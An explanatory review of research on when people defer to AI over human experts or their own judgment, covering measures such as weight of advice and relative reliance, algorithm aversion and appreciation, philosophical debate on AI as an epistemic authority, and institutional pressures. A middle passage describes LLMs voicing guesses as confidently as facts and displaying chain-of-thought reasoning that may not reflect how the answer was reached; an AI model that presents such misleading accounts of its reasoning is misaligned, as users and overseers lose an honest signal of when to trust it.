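# When people defer to AI over human experts and their own judgment

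## What deference to AI means and how it is measured

Deference to AI means adopting an AI system's answer because the system gave it, without judging the question independently. A patient who stops taking a drug because ChatGPT said to is deferring. So is a lawyer who files a brief citing cases that a chatbot supplied and nobody checked. People have long deferred to doctors, solicitors, teachers and newspapers. Many now ask the same questions of large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. Professionals in medicine, law, education and journalism also ask LLMs questions they used to settle themselves.

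Researchers worry about both over-reliance, which is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance often stems from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Under-reliance may stem from algorithm aversion, the discounting of advice because a machine gave it. A remedy for one mistake can make the other worse, so it matters which one people are making. This is hard to determine because studies of "reliance" have measured quite different things.

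### Authority, tools, reasons and trust

A source has epistemic authority on a question when people accept its word because they think it knows better than they do. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), an overview of the philosophical debate, limits this authority to a particular subject and time. A virologist, for example, may be an authority on a pandemic but not on plumbing. The gap in knowledge also has to be large. Someone who is right 78% of the time would not normally treat a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority. Authority does not require expertise, so a stranger who tells you the time can have authority on that one point without being an expert.

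Jäger also distinguishes perceived authority from actual authority. A person can mistake a charlatan for an expert, or fail to notice that a colleague knows far more than they do. Studies of behaviour measure perceived authority. To establish whether an AI system really is better placed than its user, researchers have to assess its accuracy on the task separately.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives the clearest account of what it takes to defer. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of her 2012 book of the same name, picks out two of her conditions. Under preemption, the fact that the authority believes something replaces my own reasons rather than adding to them. Under content-independence, my reason for believing the authority does not depend on what it believes, so if it had held the opposite view, I would have had reason to hold that view too. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange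 (2025) applies preemption to AI systems and rejects it, arguing that users should treat an AI output as one reason among their others. Whether people ought to defer is separate from whether they do, but a similar contrast appears when deference is measured, as some people adopt an AI's answer whole and others move part of the way towards it.

Content-independence is a usable test for distinguishing deference from persuasion. Suppose a student asks an LLM whether 391 is prime, and it says no, because 17 times 23 is 391. If she does the multiplication, she now has her own reason to believe the answer, and that reason would be just as good if a classmate had supplied it. If she writes down "not prime" but would have written "prime" just as readily if the LLM had said so, she has deferred.

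The same test separates deference from the use of a tool. The difference lies in what the person does with the output, not in the kind of object, since Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. A lawyer who asks an LLM for possibly relevant cases and then reads each one in a law database has used a search tool. If the lawyer instead pastes the same list into a brief without checking it, that is deference. Actual users are spread between these two cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a range from instrumental use to near-total deference, and cites work in which a person's place on it varies with the task, the field and their own expertise.

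Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is something people do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that taking the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on advice.

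In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI in a questionnaire also tended to follow its advice more often afterwards (r = 0.425). But their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a poll on trust is weak evidence about what people do with a particular answer.

### First answer, advice, final answer

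To measure deference, a researcher needs to know what a person would have answered alone. The standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, takes its design from older research on human advice. The "judge" is the person deciding, and the "advisor" is now often an AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Afterward, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. Any change between the two predictions came after the advice, so the researchers could attribute it to the advice.

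When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, the AI's estimate is 60, and the person's final estimate is 55. The person moved 15 of the 20 units toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway toward it, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

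The formula can't produce a weight when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small movements can produce extreme weights. For example, a person who starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 63 gets a weight of 2.5. Researchers therefore exclude such cases or limit the values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, dropped cases where the first estimate and the advice were less than five units apart and limited every weight to the range from 0 to 1. The average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting one pooled weight to the same kind of rounds instead gave 0.55 for the personal AI. Comparisons across studies therefore need to account for how the weights were computed.

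People can also behave very differently and still produce the same average. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people copied it and half ignored it. Only the copiers defer in the full sense. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore reports separately how often people changed their answer and how far they moved when they did.

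The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether following the advice made the estimate more accurate. If the true value in the example was 42, the person started two units away and finished thirteen away. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises older research in which advice that people considered perfect shifted their final estimates by almost 50%, advice they considered average by about 30%, and even advice they considered bad by about 10%.

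### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

Many questions, such as whether a bone is broken, have no intermediate answer. For these, researchers often count how frequently people end up agreeing with the AI, or how frequently they change their answer after seeing its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight measured agreement and eight measured changed answers. Agreement is the weaker measure of deference because a competent person and a competent AI will agree on most easy cases even if the person doesn't defer.

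An experiment can measure deference only when the advice contradicts the participant's own answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) first tested its procedure on ten students, and none changed an answer that the advice confirmed. So the main experiment showed participants advice only when it contradicted their answer.

Schemmer and colleagues excluded cases in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer and computed two rates from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

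In an invented example, a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 scans, each of which could show any of several conditions. The AI is right on 60, the doctor on 30 and neither on 10. The doctor would get 60 right if she always switched to the AI's answer and 30 if she never did. If she switches on 45 of the 60 scans where the AI is right and on 6 of the 30 where she is right, she gets 45 right by switching and 24 by keeping her own answer. Her total is 69, more than she or the AI would get alone. Her two rates are 75% (45/60) for switching when the AI is right and 80% (24/30) for keeping her own answer when she is right.

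The table adds two more doctors who switch exactly as often as she does. It leaves out the ten scans that both got wrong, since switching between two wrong answers changes nothing.

| Doctor | Switches where AI is right (of 60) | Switches where doctor is right (of 30) | Total switches | Right answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 60 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 100% | 0% |
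| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| Switches selectively | 45 | 6 | 51 | 69 | 75% | 80% |
| Switches at random | 34 | 17 | 51 | 47 | 57% | 43% |
| Switches in the wrong places | 21 | 30 | 51 | 21 | 35% | 0% |

Three of these doctors accepted the AI's answer 51 times out of 90, but they finished with 69, 47 and 21 right answers, so the acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish them. A high rate is not a sign of excessive deference either. The doctor who accepts everything does better than the one who switches at random, because the AI is right more often than the doctor and the random switcher cannot tell when it is wrong. If the numbers were reversed, so that the doctor was right on 60 and the AI on 30, accepting everything would be the worse policy, even though the acceptance rate would be the same. Whether deference is excessive depends on how often each party is right and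 on whether the person switches to the AI's answer in the right cases.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can also mislead. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI on 90 scans, of which the AI is right on 60 and she is right on 30. If she cannot tell good advice from bad and switches to the AI's answer on half the scans of each kind, she gets 30 + 15 = 45 right. If a new screen design leads her to switch on four-fifths of each, she gets 48 + 6 = 54 right, even though she is no better at judging the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar. Adding written explanations to the advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

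Calibrated deference, in contrast, means following AI as much as its reliability warrants, and so more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of system than an LLM. It was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. When people started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but it also means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of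 the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice.

But 71.9% also means that participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 28.1% of the cases where that could happen. They gave up a wrong answer for a right one in 29.6% of the cases where they could, so they were about equally reluctant to switch whether the advice was good or bad. A second group, whose advice came with the most influential words highlighted, was only slightly better at telling good advice from bad, switching to the right answer in 38.9% of such cases and to the wrong one in about 31%.

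Researchers need to report both rates because one can rise while the other falls, and reporting only the rise would make the result look like a success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed influential features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

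The two rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, including those where both are wrong in the same way. Such correlated errors matter a great deal to a hospital or a court that relies on one to catch the other's mistakes. The method also requires people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the beginning. Committing to an answer beforehand may also make people cling to it, in which case the standard experiment would understate how much they defer at work.

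### What each kind of study can show

In a source-label experiment, people see the same advice attributed to different sources, such as "AI" and "physician". Only the label changes, so any difference in acceptance comes from the source's standing, which isolates authority about as well as an experiment can. The comparison does not show whether people were right to accept the advice. To measure that, researchers make a known share of the advice wrong.

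van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, did both at once. They showed 46 online participants X-rays of limbs, each with a verdict of "fractured" or "not fractured" under the label "AI" or "other participants". About a third of the verdicts were wrong. People agreed with 82% of the correct verdicts and 26% of the wrong ones. The label made no difference to how often they agreed, though they took 90 milliseconds longer over advice marked as AI. A second experiment, which attributed the human advice to expert radiologists, repeated the main findings. By the standard of calibrated deference these laypeople did rather well, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the fractures that were easiest to see. And because nobody gave a first answer, some of the 26% may be mistakes that participants would have made without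 any advice.

Another drawback of planting errors is that experiments need many of them. Advisers build a reputation slowly and lose it after a couple of bad suggestions, according to research summarised in *Right, No Matter Why*. People who see an error in every third case may therefore become warier than they would with a system that errs once in a hundred. Over-reliance on a very accurate AI could then be worse than it appears in these experiments.

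The experiments are also limited by their participants and tasks. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used laypeople or online crowd workers and that seven only simulated the AI. Most posed questions with one correct answer and a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. But an LLM's reply to a legal or medical question may run to several paragraphs, with three sound points and one fabrication, and a reader can defer to some of it and check the rest. The weight of advice and the two rates would need adjustment to measure this partial deference.

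Field trials avoid the problem of artificial tasks by studying people at their actual jobs. Researchers assign clinicians, teachers or others to work with or without an AI, ideally at random, and compare the outcomes. A good trial can show whether patients or pupils end up better off, but usually not why. If diagnoses improve, the doctors may have accepted all the advice of an AI that was nearly always right, or they may have sorted good advice from bad. The difference matters if the AI starts to fail, because doctors who accept everything would accept its mistakes too.

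Usage logs record what people do outside of studies, often on a large scale. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites usage data on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, showing that fewer than 1% of searchers click a link to check the summary against its source. This is good evidence that people rarely verify the summaries but weaker evidence that they defer to them, because someone who does not click may have believed the summary, doubted it, already known the answer or not cared enough to find out. Logs also seldom show whether the summary was correct.

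Surveys can measure what people think of the source, which logs cannot. Most ask about trust, but in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) tried to measure how much authority people attribute to AI. They coined "algority" for a person's propensity to grant epistemic authority to algorithms in situations where they might otherwise defer to human experts. Their questionnaire, completed by 610 people in Italy, used existing scales for trust in automation, belief in its perfection and respect for authority, along with scenarios they wrote themselves. One scenario asked whether an AI makes fewer errors than renowned experts. Another asked respondents to imagine being falsely accused of a crime and to choose between a judge, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and panels with access to such an AI. Others involved a job interview, a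 mortgage application and a drive on which a friend's directions conflict with the satellite navigation.

In most of the scenarios, people who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to grant it authority. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, so even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. People with more traditional attitudes to authority were slightly less willing to have an AI judge them in the criminal case (a correlation of −0.11). Milella and Cabitza consider the effects too small to produce noticeably different behaviour. They began with computer science students in Milan and let the questionnaire spread from there, so over 60% of the respondents were under 26. They collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2024, when few people had much experience with LLMs.

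The weak correlations give some support for treating authority and trust as separate, though they could also mean that single questions about imaginary situations measure neither very well. Several of the items are about how accurate respondents expect an AI to be, which is a reason for deferring rather than deference itself. The driving question comes closest to measuring deference because respondents must choose between two sources. But the answer that favours the navigation system includes the explanation that the system has just been updated and may be steering the driver around a closed road, so the question can't distinguish respondents who found that explanation convincing from those who always follow the system.

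## Four views of how much authority AI has and deserves

Some researchers think people follow AI too readily, while others think people reject it too readily. Several philosophers think deference is right once an AI system has proved reliable, but disagree about what form it should take. Other writers think employers, regulators and software designers have more influence than users over who follows an AI. Each of these views can be right in some settings. The same hospital could have patients who believe a chatbot too easily and consultants who ignore correct warnings from a scanner.

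### People defer too much

Psychologists who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s described two mistakes that pilots made with automated systems. A pilot could miss a problem because the system had not flagged it, or act on a false alert even though the other instruments contradicted it. The psychologists called the tendency behind both mistakes automation bias. A doctor using an LLM can make the same mistakes by overlooking a disease the LLM left off its list or accepting an incorrect diagnosis it ranked first.

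People who hold this view think LLMs make the problem worse because they answer fluently. When people take advice from another person, they listen for signs that the question is beyond the adviser's competence. A junior doctor who is guessing, for example, usually sounds unsure. Lange lists signs such as hesitation, self-doubt, logical errors and departures from a field's accepted methods, and argues that AI systems lack clear signs of this kind. An LLM can word a guess exactly as it words a well-established fact.

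*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests that a confident tone may be so persuasive because people in ordinary conversation expect each other to say only what they believe or have evidence for. It cites research in which people relied on how confident a witness seemed, even when the testimony contained contradictions and bad logic.

Its main target is chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many LLMs generate before their final answer. This text doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary of it or a label such as "planning". Yet it reads like a person thinking and having second thoughts, so LLMs now display something like the hesitation that Lange found missing. But if the displayed doubts have little to do with how the model reached its answer, they won't help readers spot a bad answer.

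People defer to AI only when they think it knows better than they do. Human-like language isn't enough on its own, since few of us would ask a random person to calculate a drug dose. The paper attributes the belief that AI knows better partly to marketing and partly to studies comparing AI with doctors. It cites a systematic review which found that very few of the studies reporting that AI did better had a design that could reliably show this. Most of those studies tested an earlier generation of systems, so they tell us more about the origins of AI's reputation than about what LLMs can do now.

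Experience with simple machines corrects false beliefs of this kind. If a washing machine always finishes later than the time on its display, its owner soon learns to discount the display. A chatbot's reliability is harder to judge from experience, because its accuracy varies from one question to the next and users often never find out whether an answer was right.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that harm remains even when the answers are accurate. It uses the word "epistemia" for what happens when a fluent answer replaces checking claims against evidence and revising them. One reason it gives is that a generative model has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. That describes an LLM answering from its training alone better than it describes current systems that search, run code and revise a draft before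 they reply. But the complaint about users applies to both, because someone who receives a finished answer can still skip finding out why it is true. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists may similarly come to believe they understand more about the world than they do.

Most of this is argument rather than measurement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* says its evidence that misconceptions drive deference is anecdotal, and accepts that displayed reasoning may not increase deference at all. The case depends on experiments that plant errors and count how many people catch them, such as those by Shaw and Nave. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

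### People defer too little

The opposite view is based on a long record of statistical formulas beating expert judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. If formulas are usually more accurate, people who insist on deciding for themselves will make more wrong diagnoses and bad admissions decisions.

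Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive human mistakes more easily than machine mistakes. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and loses twenty minutes will probably forgive herself. If her satellite navigation had suggested the same detour, she might stop using it.

They tested this in five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory played an admissions officer. They read application data on past business students and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model also made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the results of 15 of their own forecasts, 15 of the model's, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the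 truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it was the better forecaster. Seeing the results of human forecasts did not make them significantly less likely to bet on the human. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where the human forecasts had nearly twice the error of the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

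In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers credit the psychologist Hillel Einhorn with the explanation that people expect machines to err but believe humans are capable of perfection. The 2015 data count against it, because participants in every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. But their expectations of both were far too high. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no results expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it managed 6. They expected about 17 from a human forecaster, who managed about 2. The model fell further short of expectations, so its results may have disappointed people more.

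Popular accounts often overstate this finding. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When People Don't Trust Algorithms*, an interview with Dietvorst, opens by stating that people consistently follow their own judgment even when evidence shows that an algorithm would do better. But in one airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, most of those who had seen it err still bet on it (55%, compared with 63% of those who had not).

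*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often start out preferring an algorithm's advice to other people's. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the suggestion "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some were told that the suggestion came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the suggestion when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of song rankings, and 38% and 26% for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive. On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected participants to rely more on the human advice.

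The two teams got different results partly because they asked different questions. Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice under different labels, with no feedback on whether it was right. Dietvorst and colleagues varied what people saw of each forecaster's accuracy before making them bet entirely on one. Most of their studies also compared the model with the participant's own judgment, whereas the label experiments compared two outside advisers.

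Logg and colleagues tested how much that last difference mattered by repeating the airline task without the feedback. 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. That attachment can't explain all of it, because in the last of the 2015 studies, people who had seen the model err also turned away from it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

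The findings are fairly consistent. People tend to favour an algorithm, or at least accept it, until they see it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 research who had seen no results either preferred the model or had no clear preference.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 others. One more guess would barely change an average of 314, so the sensible weight of advice was close to 1, but people gave it 0.34. For advice from a single random person, the sensible weight was 0.5 and people gave 0.24. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the sensible weight. Seventy US national security professionals gave less weight to advice of every kind than laypeople did, and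 their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had the same algorithmic advice.

Neither team studied LLMs, but the difference between their designs suggests where each mistake is likely. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn whether it was right, so she is much like Logg's participants. A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results is more like Dietvorst's participants, and could reject a system that is better than she is.

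### Deference is right where an AI has proved reliable

Philosophers have spent less time on how much people defer than on how a reasonable person would treat a source known to be better than they are. Zagzebski's answer is preemption. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she took the idea from Joseph Raz, who argued that the orders of a legitimate political authority replace a citizen's own weighing of what to do.

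The main argument for preemption is the authority's track record. If a source is right more often than I am, mixing in my own view will usually lower my accuracy.

In the earlier table, the invented doctor who always switched to the AI's answer got 60 scans right, while the one who switched at random got only 47.

But the doctor who switched selectively got 69. Preemption is the best policy for someone who can't tell when the authority is wrong, but a person who sometimes can does better by continuing to weigh her own reasons.

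This is roughly what Lange wants. He accepts that some AI systems may count as authorities and sees why preemption looks attractive for them, because they don't get tired and can be very accurate in a narrow field. But he thinks three old objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI.

The simplest objection is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows. A patient can ask her doctor whether he took her allergy into account. Lange argues that people may assume an opaque system with a strong record has already done so. He also worries about people stuck in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. They can sometimes catch a human authority in a contradiction or an obvious bias, but an AI system may also shape what they read in ways they can't see. His last objection is that a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has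 no reasons to support her conclusion, so she can't build on it or notice when it stops making sense.

In place of preemption, Lange proposes a "total evidence" rule. Users should defer to a proven AI by default but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
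- a human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees;
- the user has information that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is closer to preemption than it sounds, because the user accepts the answer when none of the four situations arises. Unlike with preemption, though, she has to stay alert and competent enough to recognise those situations. Lange counts this as an advantage because it keeps experts in practice and gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics or law.

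The fourth exception is the hardest to apply. Users can rarely be sure what information an opaque system used, and overconfident experts will nearly always believe they know something relevant that it lacked. The national security professionals who ignored good advice could have given the same defense. Lange's rule therefore beats simple deference only if people are right more often than the AI in the cases where they overrule it.

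Lange also sets a high standard for the systems. They need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability and some way for users to notice problems. He thinks few current systems meet this standard, though narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical testing come close. A chatbot that takes questions on any subject is much further from meeting it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether AI can be an authority at all. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments. Rico Hauswald, whose work Lange draws on, defends a functional account, in which a source only needs to be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. An AI system could then qualify without believing anything. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that an LLM can't be an authority because it can't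 take responsibility or answer for what it says. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and opposes the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them.

Part of this dispute is about what to call the AI system. Someone deciding whether to act on its diagnosis needs to know how often it is right, whatever it is called. But accountability also has practical effects. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to admit uncertainty, and her patient can file a complaint against her.

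In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that experts and AI systems are the same kind of black box just because both are opaque. She criticises a popular argument that if patients may blindly trust a cardiologist, they may also blindly trust a neural network, since they can follow the cardiologist's reasoning no better than the network's. In the abstract for a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to presenting AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

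Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that the comparison with experts requires only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They reject Boisseau's objections and conclude that AI is a new kind of case, in which something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

The classification matters because people check instruments and experts in different ways. A hospital tests a thermometer against a known temperature and uses it within a stated range. It hires a doctor on her qualifications, and her colleagues can ask her to explain a decision. Testing in advance works well for an AI that reads one type of scan, but nobody can test an LLM on everything people will ask it. People can easily ask an LLM to explain an answer, but its explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. If Majszak and Sartori are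 right that AI can belong to both categories, neither kind of check may be enough by itself.

### Institutions move authority more than individuals do

One view is that people's working conditions explain more about their deference to AI than their trust in machines does. A nurse who follows a dosing recommendation, for example, may have no opinion about AI. Her hospital bought the software, put the recommendation on her screen and gave her a few minutes per patient.

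Judging a question independently takes time, so workload strongly affects how much people defer to AI. If a hospital buys an AI to read scans and then halves the time radiologists have for each scan, they will have to accept most of its readings, whatever they think of them. Defaults also encourage deference. When software fills in the AI's answer and requires a written reason only from people who change it, agreeing is easier than disagreeing.

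Liability could make people more or less likely to defer to AI. A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can find, while one who wrongly follows it can say that she used the approved tool. But if courts hold her responsible for every decision regardless of the tool, she has a good reason to check its advice. If an organisation removes the second radiologist, subeditor or senior lawyer who used to check the work, more errors will get through even if the remaining person defers no more than before.

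Lawmakers often respond by requiring a human to take part in the decision. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, Barot (2024) examines two obstacles to making this work: people's biased trust in the system and the opacity of its suggestions. If the reviewer approves whatever the system suggests, the two appear to have agreed, but only the system has judged the case.

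Hila (2024) claims in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that deference can be sensible for each person and still harm the group. Hila starts from the fact that the justification for what people believe is spread across groups of people. Nobody has time to check everything, so people rely on others to do some of the checking, which works only if the others actually do it.

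If five doctors vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, because three or more seldom go wrong on the same case. If they can also consult an AI that is right 90% of the time, any one of them would be more accurate by deferring to it. But if all five defer, the panel repeats the AI's answer and its accuracy falls from 94% to 90%.

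The example's assumptions favour the doctors. Doctors who trained together often share the same blind spots, so a real panel would be less accurate than the calculation suggests. An AI that was right 97% of the time would be more accurate than even the panel in the example. The doctors could also write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, then count the AI's answer as one more vote. Still, the example shows why an organisation can't work out the effect of an AI by adding up the gains to each employee. If its reviewers tend to make the same errors, the organisation has no real second opinion, however many reviewers it has. And if everyone follows the AI, there are no disagreements to alert the organisation when the AI starts to fail.

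*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a related problem in research. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't fully assess. According to a widely accepted account, this dependence is acceptable because scientists trust one another, and this kind of trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. An opaque AI system can't answer for what it does, so the account doesn't justify depending on it. One possible reply is that the people who tested the system can answer for it. That would help, provided they tested it on the kind of task scientists now use it for and would hear about its failures.

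Public debate could lose its means of correction in the same way. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that proposals to fight misinformation with a centralised AI, including one guided by expert consensus, risk placing too much confidence in authorities that can be wrong. It prefers an approach inspired by John Stuart Mill, in which AI supports open argument among human intermediaries. But open argument also exposes people to false claims, so the case for it depends on whether people sort good arguments from bad ones over time.

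In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe LLMs as agents that shape shared knowledge as well as answer questions. They say it matters whether LLMs meet both individual and collective standards. An LLM could satisfy each user and still do badly by collective standards, for example by giving millions of people the same mistaken answer.

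### Where the views disagree about the facts

No experiment will settle whether an unaccountable machine deserves to be called an authority, but researchers can test the four views' differing predictions about how people and institutions behave.

Logg and colleagues' participants favoured an algorithm over other laypeople, but that is little evidence of whether they would choose it over a doctor or a lawyer. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. If that preference still holds now that people have LLMs, fears of mass deference seem exaggerated, at least for people who can afford a doctor.

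Whether people notice AI errors matters to almost everyone in this debate. Those who argue that people defer too much assume that people usually miss these errors. Lange's rule works only if people notice them at least some of the time. If people can't notice them, it makes sense for them to follow a system that is better than they are and avoid one that is worse, so whoever tests the systems makes most of the decision.

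The claim that people defer too little is most worrying when applied to experts, because they make the decisions with the highest stakes. Experts may be ignoring good advice, as the national security professionals did, or they may know things about their patients and clients that the AI doesn't, which would justify some of their resistance. To tell which, researchers need to count how often experts were right when they overruled the AI.

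Lawyers' use of AI is a test of whether requiring people to check AI output is effective. Lawyers are already responsible for what they file, and judges can punish them for fabricated citations. If penalties make lawyers check, institutions can keep the benefits of AI by holding someone responsible for its output. Workload and habit may affect lawyers more than the threat of a fine if the fabrications continue.

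The slowest effects are on skill and on outside checks. Lange's rule depends on experts staying good enough to recognise when an AI is wrong, but they could lose that ability after a few years of successful deference. Independent reviewers, opposing lawyers and rival newspapers might then catch errors that an individual misses, unless they also rely on the same AI.

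## Whether the public prefers AI to doctors and lawyers

Most people say they prefer advice from a human professional to advice from an AI. But when they read both without knowing which is which, they often rate the AI's advice as highly as the professional's, or higher. The contrast is clearest for medical and ethical questions and weaker for legal ones. Neither finding shows what people do outside a study, when they can ask ChatGPT about a rash immediately but have to wait weeks to see a dermatologist.

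### When people don't know who wrote the advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. They had GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate and 44% as low in accuracy.

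In one experiment, 98 people recruited online tried to tell the doctors' answers from the AI's and did about as well as guessing. In another, 96 people who didn't know the source of the answers judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were about equally willing to follow all three.

The evidence that people trusted bad advice is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An AI answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so the low-accuracy group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians who sorted the answers also knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

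The doctors' answers also weren't very hard to beat. One, on how an American football player should tape his fingers, is full of typos and hard to follow. Participants said they understood the doctors' answers less well than the AI's, so they may have been comparing clear writing with hurried writing.

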